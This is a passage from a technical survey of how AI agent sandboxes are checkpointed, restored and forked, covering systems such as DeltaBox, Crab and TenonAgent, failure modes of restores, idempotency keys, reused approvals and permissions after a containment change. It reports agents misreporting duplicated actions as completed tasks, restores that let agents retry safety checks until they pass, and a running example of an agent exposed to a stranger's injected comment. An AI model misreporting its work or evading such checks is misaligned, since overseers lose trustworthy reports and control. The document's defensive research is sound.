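| CubeSandbox (virtual machines) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (virtual machines) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copying files and repeating all earlier actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox's checkpoints added no delay, because they ran while the agent was waiting for the model. In full replays, checkpoints and restores took 41.5 per cent of the total time on E2B and 46.3 per cent on CubeSandbox, compared with 1 to 2 per cent on DeltaBox. Docker, the widely used container software, can save a container's files as a new image, but this doesn't save the running programs. According to the paper, saving the image takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and restarting from it takes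 1 to 10 seconds.

Part of DeltaBox's advantage comes from weaker separation. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give each line of the search its own virtual machine. DeltaBox runs all the lines in one machine, where they share a kernel, the network proxy and any files outside the project, and it checkpoints none of these. This is reasonable for an agent that compares several fixes to one bug, but less suitable for recovering from an attack, because a program that had taken over the shared kernel would still control it after a rollback. A DeltaBox restore also leaves the agent in the same machine, so on its own it doesn't change the limits that machine sets.

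*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of shared memory to a whole container, including programs with many threads. It builds on gVisor, whose substitute kernel keeps the container's process and file records in an ordinary program, so it can duplicate those records without administrator rights or changes to the host's kernel. The researchers tested it on Innovus, a slow-loading chip-design program. Saving a session and loading it into a second copy of Innovus took 86.5 seconds, while forking the container took 1.03 seconds. Right after the fork, six copies needed 7.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 25.1. Once each copy had done some work of its own, they needed 12.2 gigabytes instead of 27.9.

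TimeTravelContainer can also fork a container onto another machine. The new copy starts immediately with empty memory and fetches each piece of memory when needed, either from the old machine or from shared storage. If the pieces come from the old machine, the new copy depends on that machine until the copying is complete.

### How Crab decides which turns need a checkpoint

Systems can reduce checkpointing overhead by taking fewer checkpoints, as well as by reducing the work each one requires. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine, because the sandboxes competed for its disks. Yet most turns change nothing that a restore would need, because agents spend much of their time reading and searching files.

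It is hard to tell which turns those are. In the recorded runs, 60.4 per cent of tool calls ran a shell command, and it is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. A command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or starts a server. Crab therefore ignores the text and observes what the command did.

Crab places a proxy between the harness and the model. When the harness sends its next request, the commands from the last turn must have finished, so Crab forwards the request and checks what has changed since the last checkpoint. Small monitoring programs in the kernel record changes to files. Linux's records show which processes have started or ended, and whether those still running have written to their memory. Crab counts only changes that last, so it ignores a helper process that has exited. It then saves the files, the processes, both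 or neither.

Crab usually finishes saving before the model's reply arrives. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it until the checkpoint is complete, so no turn begins before the previous turn's state is saved.

Wu and colleagues tested this detection by hand-labelling the 2,063 turns from 100 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Only 99 turns changed the running processes and 575 changed files. Crab missed none of them. It wrongly flagged another 34 turns as file changes, but these errors were mostly harmless because saving files takes only tens of milliseconds. Across three agents, Crab skipped the checkpoint on 70 to 87 per cent of turns. Tasks with one crash and recovery took at most 1.9 per cent longer than uninterrupted ones.

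DeltaBox has an optional rule that skips a turn's memory checkpoint only if every part of the command is on a list of read-only operations. It treats any unfamiliar operation as a change. To restore a skipped turn, DeltaBox goes back to the last full checkpoint and repeats the read-only commands.

Both systems judge a turn by whether the agent could continue its work without a record of that turn. Isolation needs a different test. When the agent in the running example reads the stranger's comment or the database password, no file or process changes, so Crab would not save the sandbox. Crab would still record the comment and the password in its log of the conversation, which it updates every turn. An operator looking for the last state before the agent read the comment would have to search that log, because the sandbox's checkpoints don't mark the point.

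### Discarding the sandbox between actions

*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) arranges the work so that there are no running programs to save. It is designed to fit more agents on one machine. A sandbox holds memory even while its agent waits for the model. In one run, the sandbox used 469 megabytes during a burst of work and still held about 150 afterwards. When memory is short, TenonAgent destroys idle sandboxes and rebuilds each one when its agent next needs to act.

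A controller outside the sandbox keeps the conversation and the agent's progress. TenonAgent discards a sandbox only if four conditions hold:

- The controller has all the records of the conversation and the workflow, and nothing in them depends on the sandbox's memory.
- Each action runs as a new process, and no later action needs a background server, an open connection, a shell session or a running interpreter left by an earlier one.
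- Every changed file that a later action needs is in a declared directory, and TenonAgent can rebuild everything else from a base image.
- The current action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the results.

Fixed rules, rather than a language model, check these conditions. The controller first stops sending new actions. It then copies the declared directories to durable storage and writes a recovery record that links the completed action, the saved files and the configuration of the base environment. It destroys the sandbox only if all these steps succeed. If a later rebuild fails, the controller blocks the agent and retries from the record, so the agent never continues in a half-built environment.

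With 8 gigabytes of memory, TenonAgent finished a batch of scientific tasks in 7.9 minutes, compared with 43.4 minutes for the same agents without memory management. That gain comes not only from discarding sandboxes but also from how TenonAgent schedules actions and slows down programs whose memory is growing.

The running example breaks the second condition because the agent left its test server running. TenonAgent would keep that sandbox. The agent could meet the condition by starting the server for each test and stopping it afterwards. This takes a little more time, but there is then no live process to save.

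Zhang and colleagues' design would suit a containment change well, although they always rebuild the same environment. The recovery record stores the configuration separately, so an operator could substitute one with stricter limits and copy the same files into the new sandbox. The old processes' memory, including any credentials in it, would disappear with the old sandbox, but everything in the conversation and the declared files would carry over.

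### Where the harness runs

A copy of the sandbox includes the harness only if the harness runs inside it. Google's Pod snapshots can support this arrangement. A Pod is the basic unit of Kubernetes, software for running containers across many machines, and consists of one or more containers that run together. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* says a snapshot can preserve an agent's conversation history and intermediate calculations. This requires the program that holds the conversation to be in the Pod. The saved image then contains the harness's memory, including any credentials it was using, as well as the agent's files and running programs.

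The guide demonstrates restoring from a single image with a program that counts upwards. An operator takes a snapshot and suspends the sandbox, which deletes the Pod. When the operator later resumes the sandbox, the count continues where it stopped. However, according to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*, the image leaves out persistent volumes, which are disks that outlast the Pod. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Pod snapshots* warns that a Pod that keeps running after a snapshot can change those disks, so the saved memory may no longer match the files on them.

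The image also leaves out custom firewall rules. If an operator enforced the agent's network limit with rules inside the Pod, something would have to reapply them after every restore.

Restoring memory into a changed environment is harder still. By default, Google restores a whole-Pod snapshot only if the new Pod's main settings, including the container image, attached volumes and security options, match the old one's exactly. An operator who tightens the security options or removes a volume therefore can't restore the old memory into the new Pod. Google also offers files-only snapshots, which skip this comparison and can start in a Pod with different settings, but they don't save memory.

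Environment variables are an exception, since an operator can change them between the snapshot and the restore. But the old values remain in the restored program's memory, and Google's software can't reliably find and replace them, so it puts the new values in a file that the program has to read.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents puts the harness outside the sandbox. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (OpenAI, 2026) gives three reasons. This separation helps keep credentials away from code that the model writes. It lets a run survive the loss of a sandbox, because the toolkit can restore the agent's state in a fresh container. It also makes the system easier to scale, because a run can use many sandboxes at once or start one only when needed. The developer describes the workspace in a manifest that specifies which files to supply and where results should go.

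An example from Temporal, a company whose software keeps long-running programs going through crashes, forks an agent by passing on a snapshot of the workspace, the conversation history and the manifest as three separate items. The new agent can run on a different sandbox provider. The snapshot contains the agent's files, but not the conversation or the harness's own credentials unless something has written them to the workspace. An operator who changes the agent's containment can therefore treat each item differently, for instance by keeping the files, editing the conversation and replacing the manifest.

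The parts can get out of sync, however, and Crab has to correct this in both arrangements. If the harness is outside and the sandbox crashes during a command, the harness is still waiting for a result that the restored sandbox has no record of. Crab runs the command again, which is safe for a local edit, but a command that had already reached an outside service could take effect twice.

If the harness is inside, its memory changes at every turn, and saving it each time would defeat the purpose of skipping turns. Crab leaves the harness out when it looks for changes, so a restored harness may be several turns behind the files. Suppose a file contains "a" and the agent adds "b" in turn 3. A harness restored to turn 2 would add "b" again and produce "abb". To prevent this, Crab answers the harness's repeated requests with recorded replies, without repeating the actions, until the harness has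 caught up.

### What carrying less state costs

In their tests of Crab, Wu and colleagues also measured how often an agent still succeeds after only part of its state is restored. For each of three agents, they chose 100 tasks that the agent had solved without interruption. They replayed each recorded run with one crash at a random point, restored some of the state, and checked whether the result was still correct.

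| State restored after the crash | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and running programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None (start again) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The benchmarks differ because SWE-bench checks only the final code change, and its tasks rarely leave a program running. Terminal-Bench checks the whole sandbox, and its tasks often depend on a server or other background program.

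A replay can't adapt to what is missing, so it might exaggerate the losses. In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, Wu and colleagues let a live model continue after the crash. With only the conversation saved, success rose from 6 per cent in the replay to 28 per cent. With the files saved too, it fell from 48 per cent to 34. Their explanation is that an agent may notice something is missing and try to repair it, and the repairs can disturb the environment further. With a live model, saving the files as well as the conversation led to success on only three more tasks out of 50.

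Starting again solved all 50 tasks and took 1.55 times as long as an uninterrupted run. On these tasks, a clean start was more reliable than a partial restore. But the choice of tasks favours clean starts, because the agent had already solved every task once and a typical uninterrupted run in the larger test lasted only two to three minutes. Restarting after a crash at a random point loses about half the run on average, or a day and a half for the three-day Codex run that Bhardwaj mentioned. Partial restores might also work better if the harness gave the agent a list of the programs that had stopped, so that it didn't have to find them by trial and error.

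For a stricter transfer, it makes sense to leave running programs behind first. Their memory is the hardest part of the state to inspect, and losing it did no harm on SWE-bench. The bug fix in the running example is similar, apart from the test server. If the agent's notes record how to start the server, the conversation and the files are probably enough. Leaving the files behind as well would do far more harm, because the agent would then have a record of edits that no longer exist.

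Crab's tests don't include keeping the files and dropping the conversation, which may be the combination a containment change needs most. In the running example, the conversation contains the stranger's comment and the database password. A new agent could start from the edited code and the old agent's notes, without the comment or the password in its context. It would have to work out again whatever the notes omit, and the notes or the code might still repeat something the stranger wrote.

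## Why can a correctly restored agent be unsafe to resume?

If an agent's log and sandbox were saved at different times, as in the earlier example, a restore can bring back the record of passing tests without the fix that made them pass. The agent may then deploy the unfixed code, even though both copies are exact.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity. After a restore, the approvals, test results, assumptions and past actions that the agent's security depends on must still fit together in one valid history of the run. The agent may instead resume in a combination of states that no uninterrupted run could have reached, such as having passing test results for code that is still unfixed. Or each piece of state may be valid, but the agent can now do something that an uninterrupted run would not allow, such as use a one-time approval twice. Both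 problems can occur even when the checkpoint is intact and the recovery software works correctly.

### Five failure modes

Wu and colleagues describe five ways a restore can break continuity. The five ways differ in what the restore brings back and what it leaves unchanged.

Missing state is anything inside the agent system that later steps rely on but the checkpoint omits. Suppose an agent validates a manifest, a file that describes what to deploy, and its framework records the result. The checkpoint includes that record but not the temporary workspace that holds the manifest. After a crash, the framework restores the record, but the workspace is recreated from its original template. The agent may then deploy a manifest it never validated. The omitted state can also be too new, if it kept changing after the checkpoint and the rollback didn't revert it.

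A checkpoint's state is inconsistent when it includes all the relevant pieces but they come from different moments, as with the tests and the unfixed code. Cline allows this by design, because it lets users restore only the files or only the task history.

The outside world can also change between the checkpoint and the restore. Suppose an agent saves a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents, and one of them then leaves the company. A restore brings back the old list, and the agent sends the next document to that former employee. Vague wording makes such mistakes more likely. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. They recommend that agents record specific times, versions and identities instead.

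An agent restored to its state before a step may repeat the step, get a different result, and take a different path. For example, a release agent tests a new build with a random selection from a large set of tests. The first selection reveals a defect, but the agent crashes before it records the failure. After the restore, it draws a selection that misses the defect, and it releases the build. Such differences are routine with language models, because the same context can produce different replies. An approval obtained on one path may also remain usable on another, and repeated rollbacks can let the agent retry a safety check until it passes.

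The last failure mode is a forgotten external effect. The restore returns the agent's records to their state before an action, but the effect of the action remains. Suppose an agent requests a new cloud credential and crashes after the service issues it but before the agent records its identifier. The restored agent requests another credential and manages only that one. The first stays active, but the agent has no record of it. If the action were a payment, repeating it would pay the recipient twice.

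### How often they occur

Wu and colleagues tested five frameworks: LangGraph, Hermes, Cline, E2B and CrewAI, which coordinates several agents with different roles. They ran each framework on 347 benchmark tasks, for 1,735 executions in total. Of the 347 tasks, 241 came from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench. The AgentBench tasks they used involved shell commands, databases and a simulated household.

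For each execution, the researchers restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's recovery function and repeated the steps that followed it where necessary. AI agents worked out which steps depended on which state, flagged possible failures and checked them against the restored system. The researchers then reviewed every case by hand. They found that 98.7 per cent of the reported failures were real and that the agents had missed 0.1 per cent of the real ones.

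The table shows the percentage of executions in which each failure appeared at least once.

| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed outside world | Replay on another path | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 65.7 | 4.9 |
| CrewAI | 94.5 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 | 2.0 |
| Hermes | 73.2 | 69.2 | 12.7 | 63.4 | 3.2 |
| Cline | 81.8 | 71.8 | 0 | 79.3 | 1.2 |
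| E2B | 0 | 0 | 15.9 | 50.4 | 0.3 |
| All five | 67.2 | 28.2 | 11.4 | 67.7 | 2.3 |

E2B showed no missing or inconsistent state because its snapshots capture everything in the sandbox at the same moment. LangGraph and CrewAI also showed no inconsistent state, but only because they save just their own records, so a mismatch between those records and the files counts as missing state.

These figures are not rates of actual harm. Wu and colleagues used a broad test, counting a piece of state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. They built attacks from a sample of 30 confirmed failures, and all of them worked, but the attacks assumed that the agent was following malicious instructions. The frameworks also save at different times, so the table is not a ranking of their security.

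Forgotten external effects look rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks have a lasting effect on an outside service. Most involve local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent that pays invoices or deploys software would have many more chances to fail this way.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that change outside services, using recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other apps. In the cases they examined, a block of the agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent received an error, rewrote the code and carried on. Of 143 such recoveries, 30 did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 15.6 to 34.4). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action.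 The rest deleted the user's data or made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product.

The estimate is rough because nearly all of these cases involved the shopping app, and one small model accounted for more than half of them. These agents still had their conversation histories, so an agent that has lost its record of the earlier changes would probably do worse.

### Why the order of recording doesn't help

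An agent can be unsafe to resume whether it records external actions before or after taking them, because a failure can occur between the two steps. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, consisting of 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources. They caused a failure between the action and the record, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Recording afterwards failed in 90 cases and could lead the agent to repeat an action that had already happened. Recording beforehand failed in 93 and could lead it to skip an action that had never happened.

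The rates are high because the researchers caused a failure between the action and its record in every run, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. But changing the order of the two steps doesn't remove the gap between them. The action takes effect at the service, while the record is in the agent's storage, and *L3M* (2026), a design for an agent harness, notes that they "remain two operations". If the agent acts first, a missing record doesn't show whether the action happened, and if it records first, an existing record doesn't show it either. In this instance of the output commit problem, the restored state is the same whether or not the action happened, so no rule based only on that state can always decide correctly whether to repeat the action.

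An agent can instead write one entry before it acts and another afterwards. If a restored agent finds only the first entry, it can tell that the outcome is uncertain, but someone still has to find out what happened. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents across several machines, tested a crash after an outside service had completed a step but before the agent had recorded it. One configuration paused instead of repeating the uncertain step, and no duplicate appeared during the pause. When the caller then asked for a retry, the step ran again, producing six duplicates in six trials.

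Checking with the service before a retry often works, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone can't guarantee a single effect if the original request may still be in transit. Suppose a request times out. If it never arrived, the agent must send it again to finish the task, and does so within some time *T* of the timeout. Let *λ* be the longest delay before a completed action appears in the service's records. If the original request takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout, everything the agent sees before it retries is the same as if the request had never arrived, so it retries and the action happens twice. Waiting longer before the check solves this only if the service has a known limit on how late a request can take effect.

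Li also tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When an action had succeeded but the reply went missing, six leading models duplicated the action in only 0.5 per cent of episodes, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated the action in 56 per cent. Across the models, agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so their reports gave the user little reason to check for duplicates.

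### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. An idempotency key makes operations like the charge safe to retry. The client attaches a unique key to its request, and the service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action.

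Li proves that resending a request with the same key until the service confirms it produces exactly one effect, even if the original arrives late. This requires the service to act on each key at most once and return the original result for repeats. In Li's experiments, the rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent when all services accepted keys instead of only some, and agents then attached a key in 98 per cent of episodes. In the tests with late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries for which the agent made up a new key did.

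Keys work only if the restarted program sends the same key again. An ordinary program can usually do this because it repeats the same calculation from the same saved state, but a language model writes the request from scratch. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even with random sampling turned off, small rounding differences in the processors running a model can change its output. The new request may therefore contain a different key, in which case the service treats it as a new action even if everything else is the same.

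Li's agents rarely changed a key, probably because the earlier request was still in their context and they could copy it. A rollback to before the request removes the key from the conversation, so the model has to make up another. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank that recognized duplicate transfers by their reference numbers. Their agent was Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B, and they saved a checkpoint just before the transfer. The agent made the transfer twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

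The comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but this was a small test with one model and simulated services. The reference numbers were also random identifiers, which would almost certainly differ on a second attempt. The result is weaker evidence about reference numbers that the model could work out again from the task, such as an invoice number. Trofimov and Novikov cite a separate study in which agents changed the reference number in 29 of 66 recoveries. Outside experiments, Zheng and colleagues found user reports of repeated actions or other side effects that outlasted a rewind in 12 agent frameworks and tools, including emails sent again and cards charged twice.

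The harness could calculate the key so the model doesn't have to supply it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key that is a hash, or short code, computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time. This works if the model repeats the request exactly within the same time period. If the model rewords an email, the hash changes and the service sends both versions.

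Keys based on content can also block actions that the task needs. Such keys would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of Trofimov and Novikov's 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how many details the keys ignored. But in 30 of the recorded cases, they would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it. A better key identifies the intended action, whatever words the model uses for it. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and use it in place of any new key that the model supplies on a retry. For the key to survive a rollback, the harness has to store it outside the state that the rollback restores.

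Even when duplicates are prevented, the agent still can't tell from that alone whether its action took effect. Xu (2026) tested a system in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that combined a log of actions, keys at the service and reconciliation (comparing the log with the service's records). After 200 crashes and replays, the full system repeated no effects, while each simpler version repeated 117. With reconciliation turned off, the system still produced no duplicates, but the outcome stayed ambiguous after all 100 crashes in which the action had already taken effect.

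### Spent approvals that return

Single-use approvals have a similar weakness. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, and the agent receives a token, a piece of data that proves the approval. The agent uses the token to delete the record. If someone then restores the agent to a point just after the approval, it has the token again but no memory of having used it. Zheng and colleagues call this authority resurrection.

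Zheng and colleagues tested the reuse of a spent token with two versions of a simulated approval service. One version checked only that the token's signature was genuine, and it accepted the spent token in both attempts. The other kept a list of used tokens and rejected it every time. Two attempts are few, but the result follows from the design, since a signature remains genuine however often the token is used. The list prevents reuse only if it also survives the restore. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored Vault's own database.

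Keeping a list of used tokens may not be enough if the agent can get a new token for the same approval. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who approves one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the reply is lost, so the agent asks again. If the system tracks only tokens, it issues a second one because the first is used up, and the agent transfers another $500.

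The CapLease system keeps a lasting record of each approval, including the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of permitted uses. A second request for the same approval returns the existing record. Before the agent acts, CapLease marks one use as "prepared" in a single step that two processes can't both complete. It also derives the idempotency key from the record, so a retry carries the same key even if the model has rewritten the request. CapLease has to recognize when two differently worded requests mean the same thing, and it rejects requests when this is unclear. The outside service also has to honour the key. If it doesn't, CapLease can limit how often it lets an action begin, but it can't guarantee that a retry has no second effect.

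Forking an agent can duplicate an unused approval, because both resulting agents start with a copy. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. After it gets approval, it forks to consider two suppliers. The system checks both forks against a shared log of authorizations that a restore doesn't delete, so once either fork pays its supplier, the other can't.

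### The replay-or-fork rule

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence as a general defence against repeated actions and spent approvals. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, it would compare each new request of this kind with the log:

- If the new request means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the old result and doesn't repeat the action. This is a replay.
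- If the request differs in an important way, such as a new recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier action. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch, which is a fork.
- If the request would use a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

A second language model compares the requests, so that ACRFence can ignore a new reference number but detect a new amount. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so nobody has measured how often this model would be wrong. They acknowledge that it might misclassify requests and that an attacker might be able to deceive it. The log could also be incomplete. If ACRFence crashed after a payment but before logging it, the restored agent's request would look new.

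Declaring a fork doesn't undo earlier effects either. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), on agents that keep a full log of events, points out that a new branch's record can leave out an earlier effect even though it happened.

### The resume contract

ACRFence deals with individual requests. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, instead sets out what a framework should guarantee whenever it resumes an agent. The main part of this resume contract consists of six properties:

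- The run continues from the last recorded point.
- Each external effect happens at most once on each branch.
- If a user returns to a decision and deliberately starts a new branch with a different answer, that branch follows the new answer.
- The framework refuses to save a checkpoint with invalid contents.
- One answer to a paused agent, such as an approval, works only once.
- The same saved records always lead to the same choice of which steps to skip and which to repeat.

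To check that a system can satisfy all six properties together, Khan modeled one in TLA+, a language for describing precisely how a system can change from one state to the next. A program then examined every state the model could reach with ten tasks, up to four crashes and several resumes. None of the 7.4 million distinct states broke the contract. Khan also obtained a machine-checked proof without these size limits. Both results concern the model and don't show that any existing framework follows the contract.

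Khan tested this separately on five frameworks, using fixed programs in place of a language model so that the results were repeatable. No two frameworks behaved alike. LangGraph repeated completed work after a crash, even when the result was already on disk, but not after a pause for human approval. When a user went back to an approval and changed the answer from yes to no, LangGraph reused the yes. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run would not repeat completed work, but one did in a test of a CrewAI workflow. The workflow's final state looked correct, and only a separate log of effects revealed the duplicate. The pydantic-graph framework could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing.

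An approval in LangGraph worked only once when attempts to resume came one after another. But when two processes resumed a paused agent at the same time, the approved action happened twice in all 10 trials. With 16 processes, it happened 16 times in every trial. A process could start the action as long as no other process had finished it, so a slow action left more time for duplicates. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before starting the action. The database accepts only one claim, and the action happened once in all 10 trials.

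Khan also proves that a framework can't always distinguish a retry from a fork using the request alone. Suppose it receives the same "yes" to the same question twice. The second might be an accidental copy, which the framework should ignore, or a user's request for a second branch, which it should start. If nothing in the request distinguishes the two, any fixed rule is wrong in one of the cases, and choosing at random is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A request for a fork therefore needs an explicit marker. The same reasoning applies to ACRFence. If a user wants a second, identical payment after a restore, comparing it with the first won't show that it's intentional.

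### Which failures the two proposals cover

Neither proposal covers all five failure modes.

| Failure mode | Replay-or-fork rule | Resume contract |
|---|---|---|
| Missing state | Not covered, because the log contains only actions | Covers the framework's own records, but not the workspace |
| Inconsistent state | Not covered | Covers the framework's own records, but not whether they match the files |
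| Changed outside world | Covers only spent credentials | Not covered |
| Replay on another path | Blocks an irreversible action that differs from the logged one | Fixes which steps run again, but not what the model does in them |
| Forgotten external effect | Covered if the log includes the effect | Forbids repeats, but relies on idempotency keys when a service's reply goes missing |

A whole-environment snapshot can prevent missing and inconsistent state if the harness is inside the environment or the operator saves the two together. The most dependable remedy for forgotten effects is a key that stays the same after a rollback, used with a service that honours it. Many services don't accept keys, so someone has to compare the agent's log with the service's records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recovery systems from 2026 and concludes that none removes the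 need for this comparison.

Changes in the outside world are the hardest to handle in advance, because any saved fact about it may be outdated. Wu and colleagues found no framework with a general way to recheck all such facts after a restore. Just before the agent acts, a harness can at least check the most important facts, such as who should receive a document, which server a name refers to and whether an approval is still unused. These checks are more urgent after a containment change, because the operator has deliberately changed some of the conditions under which the agent saved its state.

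## Which permissions should a restored agent have?

A checkpoint records the permissions an agent had when the harness saved it. After a containment change, these no longer match the permission settings of the environment that restores the agent. The harness could use the checkpoint's permissions, use the new environment's, or allow only what both allow. The third option is the safest default, but it works only for permissions that exist as records. A password in a program's memory gives access without a record, so it needs separate treatment.

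### Saved permissions, new permissions or both

Restoring the permissions saved in the checkpoint lets the agent carry on exactly as before, which is fine for recovery seconds after a crash. After a longer gap, doing so may undo revocations made since the save. In the running example, the agent would get back its permission to deploy to staging.

Using the new environment's permissions keeps those revocations in place, but it can give the agent access that it never had. Suppose the developer moves the agent to a company server where agents can read customer records by default. That default may be reasonable for an agent that starts with an empty context, but the restored agent has already read a stranger's comment, and nobody has decided that it should see customer records.

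The intersection rule gives a restored agent only the permissions that both its saved state and its current containment allow. A restore therefore can't bring back a withdrawn permission, and a move can't add a new one. The drawback is that the rule never loosens restrictions. If the developer saved the agent before opening the package registry, the restored agent can't reach the registry until the developer grants access again. This extra step gives the developer a chance to consider what the agent has read in the meantime.

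The new environment may have both a list of current grants and a ceiling for the task. Suppose the developer has revoked permission to deploy since the checkpoint, and the new ceiling allows deployment but not package downloads:

- Saved grants: *S* = {read, write, fetch packages, deploy}
- Current grants: *C* = {read, write, fetch packages}
- New ceiling: *T* = {read, write, deploy}
- Restored permissions: *S* ∩ *C* ∩ *T* = {read, write}

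The agent can't fetch packages because the ceiling excludes that permission. It can't deploy either, even though the checkpoint and the ceiling both allow deployment, because it has no current grant to do so.

Explicit denials combine the other way, so a denial on either side has to survive. If *A* is what each side allows and *D* is what it denies, then

(*A*<sub>1</sub> ∖ *D*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ (*A*<sub>2</sub> ∖ *D*<sub>2</sub>) = (*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>) ∖ (*D*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>2</sub>).

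For example, the saved rules might allow the whole workspace except the .env file, while the new environment allows all of it. A harness that carried over the saved permissions but not the saved denial would let the agent read the passwords in that file.

Some permissions, such as Claude Code's rules, which match the text of shell commands, are hard to intersect in advance. The harness can instead keep both sets of rules and allow a request only if it passes both.

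### What existing systems do

CRIU mostly restores the permissions saved in the checkpoint. It saves a program's user identity, privileges and SELinux label. SELinux is a Linux security system that labels every process and file and uses the labels to decide what each process can do. According to CRIU's *Security Enhanced Linux*, the first label for containers barred them from the network, and its successor allowed full network access. CRIU normally gives a restored process its old label, but the host's SELinux policy can block CRIU from switching to that label.

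SELinux also prevents a running program with several threads from switching to a label that grants any permission its current label lacks. CRIU avoids this restriction by setting the label before it creates the program's threads.

The CRIU manual (2024) lists an option that lets the operator choose a different security profile for the restore. For SELinux, however, CRIU ignored this choice, so an operator who specified a stricter label would not have got it. Reber (2025) fixed this in a patch titled *lsm: use the user provided lsm label*. With the patch, CRIU uses the operator's label if there is one and the saved label otherwise.

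A program can also keep access through its open files, because Linux checks a file's permissions when a program opens it, not each time the program reads from it. CRIU reopens a program's files before it restores the program's credentials, so the restored program could have a file open that it could no longer open itself. CRIU checks file permissions during a restore unless the operator turns this off, but a program can lose the right to use a file even when the file's permissions stay the same.

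The CRIU manual describes several options that would help with a containment change. An operator can restore network connections in a closed state or put the program in a different network. CRIU can also run a script after it has rebuilt everything but before the program resumes, which is a good time to remove access.

An earlier project to build checkpointing into the Linux kernel came closer to the intersection rule. Hallyn's (2009) proposed patch, *cr: capabilities*, restored a program's saved privileges only as far as the permissions of the restoring process allowed. This limits what an ordinary user can restore, but does little to limit an administrator.

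The project treated SELinux labels more cautiously. *cr: add selinux support* describes a system that saved the labels but did not restore them by default. According to the Linux Checkpoint / Restart Wiki, a user who wanted the old label had to request it and needed a special "restore" permission for it. In the discussion of *A start to credentials c/r*, Hallyn expected that a security chip would eventually sign checkpoints, and that it might then be safe to restore all of a program's credentials from a signed checkpoint. But a signature shows only that nobody has altered the checkpoint, so the permissions in it may still be out of date. These patches never became part of the standard kernel.

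In the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS, a program could use a resource only through a permission for it, called a capability. Every few minutes, both systems saved the state of the whole machine to disk, including each process and its capabilities. After a power failure, the processes resumed with the capabilities they had held at the last checkpoint.

This worked because the resources on the machine went back to the same moment as the programs that used them. A revocation made after the last checkpoint could be lost, but everything else from those few minutes was lost too. But restoring an agent's checkpoint doesn't return the staging service to its earlier state, and an operator may restore a checkpoint that is days old.

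Google's Pod snapshots combine two approaches. Google restores a Pod's memory only if the new Pod's main settings and gVisor kernel version match the old ones. But the list of settings it compares doesn't include the name of the Pod's service account, the identity the Pod uses to access Google's cloud services. An operator could apparently restore the same memory under an account with fewer permissions, so the agent's cloud access would come from the new environment. Google also closes connections to outside machines on restore, so an old connection can't keep working under the new account.

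If the operator names a snapshot that isn't ready or belongs to another namespace (a separate area of the cluster), the Pod starts fresh, according to Google Cloud's *Restore a workload from a Pod snapshot*. A fresh start doesn't restore outdated access, but the operator has to notice that the agent's work is missing.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents whose state outlasts a session. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". One risk they describe is a stored credential that still gives access long after the user meant it to expire.

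### How Agent libOS decides what an agent can do

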